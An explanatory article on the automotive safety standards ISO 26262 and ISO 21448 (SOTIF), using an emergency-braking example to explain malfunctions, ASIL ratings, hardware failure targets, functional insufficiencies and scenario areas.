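# ISO 26262 and SOTIF: Malfunctions, Functional Insufficiencies, Misuse and Machine-Learning Errors in Road Vehicles

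## Why a car can be dangerous when nothing is broken

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are international safety standards for the electronics in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise when an electronic system malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the function as designed is not good enough for the situation on the road. Engineers apply the two standards side by side but do not always agree on which one covers a given hazard.

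Automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road ahead and applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Suppose a car with AEB brakes hard on an empty highway.

In the first version of the story, a memory cell in the braking computer is defective. The radar measures 200 metres of clear road, but the defective cell changes 200 to 8. The program contains no mistake and brakes as it should if there were an obstacle 8 metres away.

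In version two, every part works. The memory holds the right values and the camera delivers a sharp picture, but the recognition software classifies a road sign as a stopped car, and the brakes come on. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) describes almost the same case, in which an AEB system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes "at X g for Y seconds".

In the third version, the manufacturer designed the function only for highways, where the obstacle is nearly always another vehicle in the same lane, and the driver has to switch it on. After some months of good experience, the driver switches it on in a city and relies on it to brake at a junction. The function is not designed to handle stop signs or traffic from the side, so the car drives through without stopping. ISO gives a closely similar example here too, in which a driver activates a highway function in town and the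 car does not react to a stop sign.

The driver behind sees the same event in versions one and two, but a mechanic can fix only the first by replacing a part, the defective memory. In version two, a new camera of the same type with the same software would make the same mistake about the same sign, and in version three there is nothing to replace.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), described automatic emergency braking (AEB) as standard on almost all light-duty vehicles in its press release of November 24, 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The release announced a proposal to give large carmakers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet a stricter performance rule. NHTSA also asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.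 Early tests on model year 2025 cars had also shown that the systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light.

### The standards and their history

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committees draft standards, and the national bodies vote on them. Publication requires approval from at least 75% of the bodies that vote, according to the foreword of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), the vocabulary part of the first ISO 26262. Compliance is voluntary unless a law, regulation or contract requires it. Contracts matter a lot because carmakers typically buy components such as the radar and the braking computer from other firms. ISO 26262 provides for an agreement in which customer and supplier settle who does which part of the safety work and who hands over which evidence.

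Both standards concern electrical and/or electronic (E/E) systems. In the AEB car, the term covers the power supply, the radar and camera, the data lines between them, the computer with its software, and the electrically controlled part of the brakes.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The first edition, published in November 2011, applied to series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, published in December 2018, extended the scope to all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) lists new requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles and guidance on semiconductors among the main changes.

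The first edition of ISO 26262 explicitly excluded the "nominal performance" of E/E systems from its scope, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing in it has failed. The scope clause listed adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, as one of the examples. On that reading, a cruise control whose radar is too coarse to pick out a motorcycle has no functional safety problem as long as the radar performs as designed.

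This gap mattered less for older functions. An airbag or a stability control system responds mainly to forces on the car itself, and the industry has long-established ways of testing both. ISO 21448 therefore excludes such systems. The gap widened when cars gained functions that depend on interpreting their surroundings. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 dropped the sentence about nominal performance but still did not cover the subject. In 2022, ISO still described the series as based on the assumption that the intended functionality is safe. Intended functionality means what the function is specified to do, at the level of the whole vehicle.

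The first document to address the gap directly was ISO/PAS 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, published in January 2019. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less consensus than a full ISO standard. This one dealt chiefly with emergency braking and with driver assistance at levels 1 and 2, the lower levels of a scale set out below. ISO allowed its use for higher levels but warned that additional measures might be necessary. Only the stated objectives were normative, so a company could claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it had achieved each one.

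ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, replaced the specification in June 2022. It covers emergency intervention systems and driving automation from level 1 to level 5. It also revises the explanation of how hazards arise and adds a clause on the period after cars reach their users. ISO's catalogue lists the standard as "to be revised".

### Hazard, risk and unreasonable risk

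Both standards define harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, so a dented bumper is not harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which ISO 26262 limits to sources that stem from malfunctioning behaviour. ISO 21448 adapts this definition by replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so that it covers dangerous vehicle behaviour whatever the cause.

Sudden braking at speed is a hazard. Whether it hurts anyone depends on the rest of the scene. On an empty highway it only frightens the driver, while with a truck thirty metres behind it can kill. In ISO's model, the truck and the inability of the people involved to control the situation in time both contribute to the harm, but neither is its source.

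Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A car that brakes briefly for no reason once a week may or may not present a similar risk to one that makes an unneeded full stop from 120 km/h once in ten million kilometres. Comparing them requires estimates of both probability and severity for each car.

Both standards aim for the absence of *unreasonable* risk, not zero risk. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition sets no numerical limit, and a society may not accept from a machine the risks it accepts from a human driver. ISO 26262 makes the judgement workable through a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which sorts hazards into automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL). Under ISO 21448, developers set and defend their own criterion, such as a maximum accident rate derived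 from traffic statistics.

AEB also shows why engineers cannot eliminate risk entirely. They can reduce false alarms by making the system wait for stronger evidence before it brakes, but it will then brake later, or not at all, for some cars that are really there.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

How much a driver can do about a hazard depends on how much of the driving the car has taken over. SAE International, an engineering association, defines the usual scale of driving automation in its document J3016. ISO 21448 adopts the scale's six levels.

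| Level of automation | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over when the system cannot go on | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | Human | Human | Human | None, as there is no system to restrict |
| 1 (assistance) | Human and system together | Human | Human | Restricted |
| 2 (partial) | System | Human | Human | Restricted |
| 3 (conditional) | System | System | Human, who must stand ready | Restricted |
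| 4 (high) | System | System | System | Restricted |
| 5 (full) | System | System | System | Unrestricted |

The step from level 2 to level 3 probably matters most for safety. A level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human has to watch the road the whole time and correct its mistakes. From level 3 upward, the system monitors the road, and if it misreads something, there may be no human watching to correct it.

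SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) does not count AEB as driving automation, and so gives it no level, because its interventions are momentary and do not change the driver's role. A vehicle with automation at any level may also have AEB. This is why the scope of ISO 21448 lists emergency intervention systems separately from levels 1 to 5. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale and found a mismatch between what J3016 provides and what those groups understand and need. They also concluded that proposing a clearly better taxonomy is far from straightforward.

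The last column of the table refers to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving function is specified to work. A manufacturer might specify divided highways, dry weather and speeds up to 130 km/h. The conditions can concern place, time and environment, and ISO also includes the state of the system itself, such as the vehicle's speed or what its sensors can perceive. Only a level 5 system has no such limits. J3016 defines the term for driving automation, but the idea also applies to the AEB car. In version three, the driver has taken the function outside its domain.

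### From sensor to brake

Engineers commonly divide a driving function into sensing, planning and acting, in that order. In the AEB car, the sensing stage turns radar echoes and camera images into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The planning stage calculates whether the car is about to hit one of them and sets how hard to brake. The acting stage builds up brake pressure. The testing clauses in ISO 21448 follow the same order, covering sensing, planning and actuation, then the integrated system.

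A system with no faults can still fall short at any stage. Its list of objects never matches the road perfectly because sensors give an incomplete and uncertain picture, which ISO notes is also true of human drivers. The planning software may lack a suitable response even when the picture is correct, and the brakes can slow the car only so quickly even when the plan is good. In version two, the problem starts with sensing. The planner receives a report of a stopped car in the lane and correctly orders braking. ISO already used the road-sign case in 2019 but gave no cause for the misidentification. The 2022 text separates the triggering condition, which is the circumstance on the road that sets off the misidentification, from the weakness in the AEB system, such as low perception accuracy.

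Machine learning is used most often in the sensing stage. A machine-learning component is software that gets its behaviour from examples instead of written rules. To build one that recognises vehicles, engineers collect many road images in which people have labelled every car, truck and cyclist. A training program feeds the images to a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, compares each output with the label, and changes the numbers slightly to bring the next output closer. After many rounds, the engineers stop adjusting the numbers and install the model in the car.

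A trained model contains no written rule for what a car looks like. If the software followed a rule such as "a stationary object in the lane, wider than 1.5 metres, is a vehicle", an engineer could read it and see how a large sign could satisfy it. With a trained model, the code may be flawless and the misclassification comes from the learned numbers, perhaps because the training images included few signs of that shape or few in low sun. In 2019 ISO described the problem as "the inability of the function to correctly comprehend the situation" and explicitly included machine-learning functions. In the 2022 text, the table of causes has a separate row for insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, with ISO 21448 as the only standard listed for them.

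### Where one standard ends and the other begins

Broadly, ISO 26262 covers dangers that arise because something in a car's electronics has failed or departs from the design. ISO 21448 covers cases where the car behaves as designed and built but is still dangerous, because the specification overlooks a situation or the technology cannot cope with it. A defective memory cell falls under ISO 26262, and a misread road sign under ISO 21448. ISO 21448 also covers a driver using a highway function in the city, as long as the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen it. Some dangers fall outside both standards, such as a hacker taking over the brakes, which a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers.

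Engineers dispute where ISO 26262 ends and SOTIF begins. ISO itself acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, which ISO 26262 covers. These faults originate in a product's design or production and so recur in every copy. ISO separates the two because they require different countermeasures. This helps a development team plan its work, but it does not settle whether a badly trained classifier is a defective part or a sound part with limits. The boundary is also unclear for foreseeable misuse, which ISO's table of causes assigns to both standards.

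## How ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions

### From fault to hazard

In the AEB example, the defective memory cell is a *fault*, an abnormal condition that can make a part of the system fail. It has no effect until the program stores a distance there. Once the computer holds 8 metres where the radar measured 200, the wrong value is an *error*. When the program reads that value and commands hard braking, the result is a *failure*. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) defines failure as the termination of an intended behaviour because a fault has manifested itself.

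Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on the level of analysis. Part 10 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a volume of guidelines, treats the failure of a component as a fault in the item that contains it. An item is the system or group of systems under analysis, here the complete AEB function. The chip's supplier sees a failed chip, while the engineer responsible for AEB sees a fault in the braking computer. For the car as a whole, the failure is braking without an obstacle. A failure at this level is a hazard only if it could contribute to an accident in certain surroundings. Sudden braking is a hazard because it could do so in traffic, unlike a frozen clock display.

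A programming error can cause the same sudden stop even when the memory is sound. Suppose a programmer has stored the distance in a variable that holds whole numbers only up to 255 and then starts again from zero. The computer will store a radar reading of 264 metres as 8, so every car with this program will brake whenever that reading occurs.

The broken cell is a *random hardware failure*. Engineers cannot predict which car it will affect or when, but they can estimate the rate of such failures across a large fleet. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that some of the underlying faults are permanent, such as a logic gate stuck at one value, while others last for a single computing cycle. The overflowing variable is a *systematic failure*, which comes from a mistake in specification or design and recurs whenever the same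 conditions do. All software failures are systematic because code does not wear out. Hardware can also have systematic faults, such as a wrongly routed connection on a circuit board.

A second memory cell protects against the random fault because two cells are unlikely to break at the same moment, but a second copy of the faulty program would store the same 8. Even when separate teams write versions independently, these tend to contain the same errors, according to research Schildbach cites, and nobody can test software as exhaustively as hardware. ISO 26262 therefore sets numerical targets for random hardware failures and relies mainly on a disciplined development process to guard against systematic ones.

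Both kinds can lead to *malfunctioning behaviour*, the term that fixes the scope of the standard. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, quote the 2018 definition: "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent". Because the definition refers to design intent, an engineer has to know what the item was supposed to do before calling its behaviour a malfunction. This is easy for the memory cell, since the designers did not intend the car to read 200 as 8. It is harder when a specification has a gap or describes the purpose only in general terms, such as "brake for obstacles". FAME's *Malfunctioning behaviour* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated mobility, applies the definition to automated driving systems almost unchanged.

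### Hazard analysis and risk assessment

Engineers carry out the HARA before they choose a processor or write code. They define the item, list its functions and ask how each function could go wrong. Guide words such as "no", "unintended", "late", "more" and "less" help them avoid missing malfunctions. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) applies this method to an AEB system and lists seven malfunctions for the braking function alone, including no braking, delayed braking, too much braking and braking that stops too soon.

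Engineers then describe what the whole vehicle would do and combine this hazard with driving situations. Each combination is a *hazardous event*. Engineers rate this event rather than the fault behind it, so the broken cell and the overflowing variable share one rating. Under ISO 26262, engineers also presume that every other sufficiently independent system works correctly (*Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, 2020). Engineers analysing the brakes can therefore assume that the steering works, and may give a swerve a lower rating than engineers analysing the steering would.

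The rating has three parts. Severity (S) is the extent of the injuries, exposure (E) is how often the car is in the driving situation, and controllability (C) is how well the people involved can avoid the harm. Exposure does not include how often the memory cell breaks.

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
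| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

A fixed table maps each combination of the three classes to an ASIL or to QM (quality management). For QM, the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

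| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Engineers can get the same result by adding the three numbers. The highest sum, 10, gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A sum of 6 or less gives QM, as does a zero in any class. A potentially fatal event can therefore be rated QM if it is rare enough or easy enough to control.

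### Rating unintended hard braking

Companies rarely publish their HARAs. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) presents one for a German truck that shields roadworks, with a reason for every class. In one event, which is close to the AEB case, the brakes come on at full force, with the anti-lock function working, while a person is driving the truck in a convoy at up to 90 km/h.

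Stolte and colleagues chose E4 because the truck uses such roads on the way to and from every job. An ordinary car would probably get the same class, since highway driving with another vehicle behind is routine. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for NHTSA, uses E4 for situations that can take up more than 10% of driving time.

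Controllability here depends on how the driver behind reacts. Stolte and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a gap of 35 metres and braking at 6 m/s². At 90 km/h, this driver travels 37.5 metres before braking and another 52 metres while braking, about 90 metres in all. If the vehicle in front brakes at 8 m/s², a plausible value for a full stop, it comes to rest after 39 metres. Including the gap, the driver behind has 74 metres in which to stop, and so hits the stationary vehicle at roughly 49 km/h. Stolte and colleagues chose C3 and pointed out that speeding and tailgating are common on German motorways, so the rating allows for drivers who follow too closely.

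Stolte and colleagues rated the severity S2. They assumed that people in the following vehicle wear seat belts and brake instinctively, so the collision happens at medium speed and causes severe injuries. S2, E4 and C3 add up to 9, which gives ASIL C.

Two neighbouring entries in the analysis by Stolte and colleagues show how much the ASIL depends on the details of the braking. When the truck slows at only 4 m/s², the driver behind can stop in time with the same reaction and the same gap. They rated that event C2, which gives ASIL B. When the truck brakes at full force without anti-lock, its wheels lock, it can no longer steer, and it may leave its lane. They rated this event S3, which gives ASIL D.

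Other analysts also reach different ratings. Abbaspour and colleagues assigned ASIL C to an AEB system that detects a false obstacle and brakes fully at highway speed. Becker and colleagues rated unintended deceleration ASIL D after assessing 201 driving situations and keeping the worst rating for each hazard. Speed may explain part of the difference. At 120 km/h, the calculation above gives a speed difference of about 57 km/h. An analyst who expects more than a tenth of crashes at that speed difference to cause injuries in the two most severe grades of the medical scale would choose S3 and arrive at ASIL D.

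Looking up the ASIL in the table is mechanical, but choosing the severity, exposure and controllability classes takes judgment. For another hazard, unintended propulsion, the analysts in the NHTSA study agreed on severity and exposure but not on whether one highway situation was C2 or C3. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, gave nine AI models 1,000 test cases from industrial HARAs, all about unintended drive force. The models described the hazards plausibly but rated them badly. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for its ASIL ratings, on a measure that counts rare and common levels equally. Misjudged controllability was one of the main causes. Stronger models have appeared since. The engineers who reviewed the cases did much better, with about 90% agreement before they settled their differences, though they had first trained together on the rating rules.

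Controllability also becomes harder to apply as automation increases. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that the controllability classes assume an attentive driver and cannot apply directly to cars at levels 4 and 5. This is only partly right for unintended braking, where the attentive driver is in the car behind. For hazards that the car's own occupants would have to correct, Schildbach expects that controllability will usually be rated C3 from level 3 upward, resulting in high ASILs.

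Koopman and Widen object more broadly that manufacturers judge hazards one at a time and consider the car safe once no single hazard presents an unreasonable risk, and that nothing in ISO 26262 explicitly requires them to add up the risk of the whole vehicle. ISO 21448 has no ASILs and starts from a simpler test, whether unintended braking is generally controllable or harmless. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that unintended AEB braking is neither.

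### Safety goals and safety mechanisms

Every hazardous event with an ASIL needs at least one *safety goal*, a requirement for the vehicle as a whole. A goal that covers several events takes the highest of their ASILs. In the NHTSA study, the goal for the braking hazard is to prevent unintended deceleration under all operating conditions, and it is rated ASIL D. Some manufacturers add a threshold, such as 0.2 g, below which deceleration does not violate the goal.

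ISO illustrates the next steps with an airbag that must not deploy without a crash. The *functional safety concept* describes what the system must do to meet this goal. Here, it must detect a collision by a second, redundant route. The *technical safety concept* describes how it does so, for example with two independent accelerometers that point in different directions and two firing circuits that must both close. Requirements for individual hardware parts and pieces of software follow from the technical safety concept, and each inherits the ASIL of the goal it serves.

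For the AEB car, the technical concept might require the computer to store every distance in two separate places and compare the two copies before braking hard. If one copy is 200 and the other is 8, the computer discards both, switches AEB off and turns on a warning light. The comparison is a *safety mechanism*. With AEB off, the car is in a *safe state*, which means a state without unreasonable risk. The mechanism must act within the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the time between the fault and the earliest possible hazardous event.

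Switching off is safe here because the driver can still brake. Schildbach points out that the standard's first edition tacitly assumed that every function could be switched off safely, but an automated car has to keep driving after a fault, at least until it can stop in a suitable place. The 2018 edition added guidance on systems that must remain available.

A well-placed mechanism can also make the rest of the system cheaper to develop. Stolte and colleagues at first assigned ASIL D to the goal of keeping their unmanned truck on the hard shoulder, which put high demands on its cameras, control logic and steering. They then added a separate limit on the steering angle, so that the truck could only drift slowly into traffic and other drivers would have time to react. This allowed them to assign ASIL D to the limiter and lower the original goal to ASIL B.

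ISO 26262 has a formal version of this idea, called *ASIL decomposition*. If two sufficiently independent parts can each meet a safety requirement alone, engineers may develop them to lower ASILs than a single part would need. Under Part 1, however, decomposition does not apply to the requirements for random hardware failures.

### Hardware targets

The hardware requirements classify faults by what prevents them from violating a safety goal. If there is no safety mechanism, the defective memory cell is a *single-point fault*, because it can cause the braking on its own. If there is a mechanism, the faults it misses are *residual faults*. A *latent fault* is one that neither the system nor the driver notices and that does harm only together with another fault. For example, a broken comparison circuit in the AEB computer has no effect until a memory cell also fails.

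Part 5 of the standard sets three targets for ASIL D:

| Measure | What it limits | ASIL D target |
|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | Share of the hardware failure rate that does not come from single-point or residual faults | At least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | Share of the remaining failure rate that does not come from latent faults | At least 90% |
| Probabilistic metric for random hardware failures | Average rate at which random failures violate the safety goal | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour |

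Engineers usually give failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. The target is 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C.

Suppose the safety-related hardware of the AEB system fails at a total rate of 500 FIT. Under the single-point metric, up to 5 FIT may cause wrong braking directly. Of the other 495 FIT, up to 49.5 may be latent. The rate of wrong braking from all random failures, including the rare pairs of failures, must still stay below 10 FIT. Suppliers often sell control units with a stated failure rate. In Schildbach's example, this rate is 3 FIT, which would leave 7 FIT for everything else.

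A fleet of one million cars that each drive 400 hours a year accumulates 400 million hours annually. At 10⁻⁸ per hour, random hardware faults would violate this one safety goal about four times a year. Schildbach considers the standard's failure rates too high for the public to accept in automated vehicles, but adds that finished systems fail far less often than their targets allow.

### Software requirements

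The overflowing variable has no comparable failure rate, because it gives the wrong distance every time the radar reports 264 metres. Part 6 of ISO 26262 therefore regulates how companies specify, design, write and test software, with stricter methods for higher ASILs. For example, developers can measure what percentage of a program's branches their tests have run. A company may use methods that the standard doesn't list if it can justify that they reach the same goal. There is a separate dispute about how well these methods suit a program whose behaviour comes from training.

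Programs often share a computer, and an error in a harmless program can affect a safety-critical one. If the radio software overwrites the memory where AEB stores distances, the car may brake even though the AEB program is correct. By default, all software on a shared computer must therefore meet the highest ASIL of any program on it. A company can avoid this by proving *freedom from interference*. Schildbach lists the usual means: hardware that blocks programs from each other's memory, a watchdog that checks whether tasks run in the right order and at the right time, and protection for messages between computers.

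Mistakes still get through, as in October 2021, when Tesla reported a defect to NHTSA that affected 11,704 cars in the United States. A software update had introduced a fault that could break the communication between two chips in the driving computer. The perception software then ran inconsistently and calculated false speeds for other vehicles, which could trigger collision warnings or emergency braking without cause. Tesla sent out corrected software and said it knew of no crashes or injuries. The case closely follows ISO's chain, from a coding fault to wrong values in the computer to unintended braking. Because the fault was systematic, every car with the update had it.

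### The assumption behind the standard

All of these measures check the car against its design and rest on the assumption that the design is safe. Koopman and Widen mention a recall that shows the weakness of this assumption. A manufacturer had programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The cars behaved as their designers intended, but this behavior was treated as a safety defect under NHTSA's recall process.

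In the 2018 edition, ISO removed the exclusion of nominal performance from the vocabulary volume but kept it in others, including Part 3, which governs the HARA and "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems". An AEB system can therefore meet every ASIL D target for its memory, processor and code and still brake for a road sign that its camera software misclassifies as a car.

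## How SOTIF explains harm without a fault

### From the road sign to the injury

ISO 21448 traces harm back along a chain of causes that starts on the road rather than in the car's electronics. In version two of the AEB example, suppose the highway bends left and a large sign on the outside of the bend is straight ahead of the car for a few seconds. The low sun washes out the sign's lettering.

Together, these circumstances form the *triggering condition*, a condition in a driving scenario that activates a weakness in the system. ISO (2022) allows a triggering condition to combine several circumstances and build up gradually. The weakness is called a *functional insufficiency*. Here, the recognition software is poor at telling a large blank rectangle from the back of a van, which makes no difference on almost any other stretch of road.

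Once activated, the insufficiency causes one element of the system, here the camera with its software, to produce a wrong result, which ISO calls an *output insufficiency*. In the example, the list of objects now contains a stopped van 60 metres ahead. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) gives missed objects, "ghost" objects and wrong predictions of another road user's path as further examples.

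The planner commands full braking for the van, and the brakes work as designed. The weakness of one element becomes *hazardous behaviour* only at this point, when it makes the vehicle as a whole behave dangerously. In other cases, it takes wrong outputs from several elements to produce hazardous behaviour.

The rest of the chain is the same as for the broken memory cell. If a truck is close behind, the sudden braking becomes a hazardous event, and harm can follow unless the truck driver stops or steers around the car in time.

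The outcome also depends on how long the wrong output lasts. Braking at 8 m/s² for half a second slows a car from 120 km/h to about 106, while braking for two seconds slows it to about 62. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, argue that ISO's model lacks the concepts to describe such differences. Their main example is the opposite error, a detector that misses a real obstacle. Missing it in a single camera frame does little harm because the car can brake harder a moment later, but repeated misses during the approach can make a crash unavoidable. They therefore propose specifying dangerous patterns of errors, such as the total time for which the detector misses an obstacle.

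Czarnecki and Kuwajima also sort the conditions in a scenario by which part of the chain they affect. An obstacle's colour can affect the camera image but not whether a lack of braking leads to harm. Road friction affects the harm but not the image, and the presence of the obstacle affects both. In the AEB case, the low sun affects only the image, and the truck affects only the harm. An engineer estimating how dangerous unneeded braking is can therefore leave out the sun, and one estimating how often the camera causes it can leave out the truck.

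The definitions behind the model are circular. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that ISO defines triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies by their contribution to hazardous behaviour but never defines hazardous behaviour. ISO's diagrams do not resolve this, because they present hazardous behaviour as the result of functional insufficiencies. Putze and colleagues suggest defining a hazard by harm alone, and hazardous behaviour as any behaviour that can lead to a hazard. A development team still has to decide, for example, how hard the car must brake before its braking counts as hazardous.

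Fu and colleagues studied more than 2,500 disengagements from California's 2021 reports, in which companies record when the automation in a self-driving prototype stopped driving or a human took over. They attributed five times as many disengagements to insufficiencies as to faults. This ratio is approximate because the companies' descriptions are often ambiguous, and it may not apply to AEB in production cars.

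### Gaps in the specification and limits of the technology

A functional insufficiency can lie in what engineers asked for or in what the technology can do. An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification that is wrong or incomplete for some situation. In one of ISO's examples, a car with adaptive cruise control follows too closely because the system's rule for headway, the distance to the vehicle in front, is incomplete. In another, the specification leaves out an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot respond properly to it, however good its camera is. ISO also includes gaps in requirements that a team derives later, for instance from its own hazard analysis.

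A *performance insufficiency* is a limit of technical capability. ISO mentions limited sensor range, limited computing performance and limited actuation, such as brakes that cannot slow the car quickly enough. It also puts the misread road sign in this category. Even sensors in working order have limits that appear only under certain conditions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the examples of airborne particles that scatter the signal, dirt on a radar's cover, and echoes that reach the sensor by more than one path.

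Computing limits are less visible. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) examines a planner that calculates a new path every 50 milliseconds and has 30 milliseconds to finish each calculation. Even if its code contains no mistake, the planner can run out of time before it finds a feasible path. If it wrongly reported that it had found one, they would treat the error as a software fault to be handled under ISO 26262.

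The same sensor can illustrate both kinds of insufficiency. A car travelling at 130 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 109 metres to stop. If the engineers specified a detection range of 100 metres, the specification is insufficient, and a sensor that meets it will still detect a stopped car too late. If they specified 150 metres and heavy rain reduces the range to 100, the sensor's performance is insufficient.

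Putze and colleagues combine a performance insufficiency with a poor specification in a winter scene, in which an automated car follows a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The performance insufficiency is the sensors' limited ability to observe the load of a vehicle ahead. Because of it, the car does not increase its distance, which shows that hazardous behaviour can consist of doing nothing. When the ice falls, the car carries out a badly specified evasive manoeuvre and either endangers a vehicle in the next lane or starts to swerve.

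A technical limit is a functional insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. For example, a camera may be unable to read the text on a distant sign, but automatic emergency braking (AEB) does not need that text. Until engineers have established that a limit can contribute to hazardous behaviour, ISO calls it a *potential* functional insufficiency. ISO also uses "potential" in this way for triggering conditions.

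### When one weak sensor is enough

The way the designers combine the sensors determines whether the camera's mistake about the sign is enough to stop the car. A *single-point* functional insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour when a trigger activates it, while a *multiple-point* one does so only together with insufficiencies of other elements. In an AEB system with a camera and a radar, a simple rule for combining them determines whether the camera's insufficiency is single-point or multiple-point.

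| Rule for braking | The camera reports a van that is not there | The camera misses a van that is there |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | Single-point: the car brakes without need | Multiple-point: the car fails to brake only if the radar misses the van too |
| Brake only if both sensors report an obstacle | Multiple-point: the car brakes without need only if the radar also reports an obstacle | Single-point: the car does not brake |

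Real systems are usually subtler than these two rules and weight each sensor according to the situation. Fu and colleagues describe systems that give more weight to the camera in clear weather and to the radar in rain.

A second sensor helps much more if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose the camera misclassifies one sign in 10,000 as a vehicle, and the radar reports an obstacle in the lane at one sign in 10,000. If the errors are independent, both occur together at one sign in 100 million. But a large metal sign on a bend also reflects radar strongly. If half of the signs that cause a camera error also cause a radar error, the combined rate is one in 20,000, only half the camera's own error rate.

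For this reason, ISO allows less demanding test targets for multiple-point insufficiencies only "subject to independence considerations", in a passage that *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* reproduces (Balu, Geissler and colleagues, 2025). The supplier Mobileye goes further in separating its sensors. In the design that Fu and colleagues describe, one channel uses only cameras, the other uses only radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and each builds its own picture of the surroundings.

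Such diversity makes it harder to compare results. Identical computers should produce identical outputs, so a majority vote can expose a faulty one. But two different driving systems can plan different but correct paths around the same parked car, so a simple vote does not work.

### The four scenario areas

The AEB system had the weakness, and cars were driving around that bend, before anyone discovered the problem with the sign. ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the function behaves hazardously in them.

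| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a stopped car on a straight road in daylight, for which AEB brakes correctly | Area 2: the sign on the bend, once engineers have found the problem |
| Unknown | Area 4: combinations nobody has considered and AEB handles well | Area 3: the sign on the bend before anyone has found the problem |

Discovering the problem moves the scenario from area 3 to area 2, but the car is no safer yet. If the engineers then change the software so that it recognises the sign, the scenario moves to area 1. The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is reasonable. Koopman and Widen describe reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios as the basis of the method.

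The two areas call for different kinds of testing. In the 2021 draft of the standard, area 2 appears in the title of clause 10 and area 3 in the title of clause 11. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, associate area 2 with verification, which locates the boundary between safe and unsafe operation, and area 3 with validation, which looks for situations the engineers have not tested. They note that an obstacle's position may be dangerous only in combination with the positions of other obstacles. A team can therefore know every element of a scenario without knowing which combination is dangerous.

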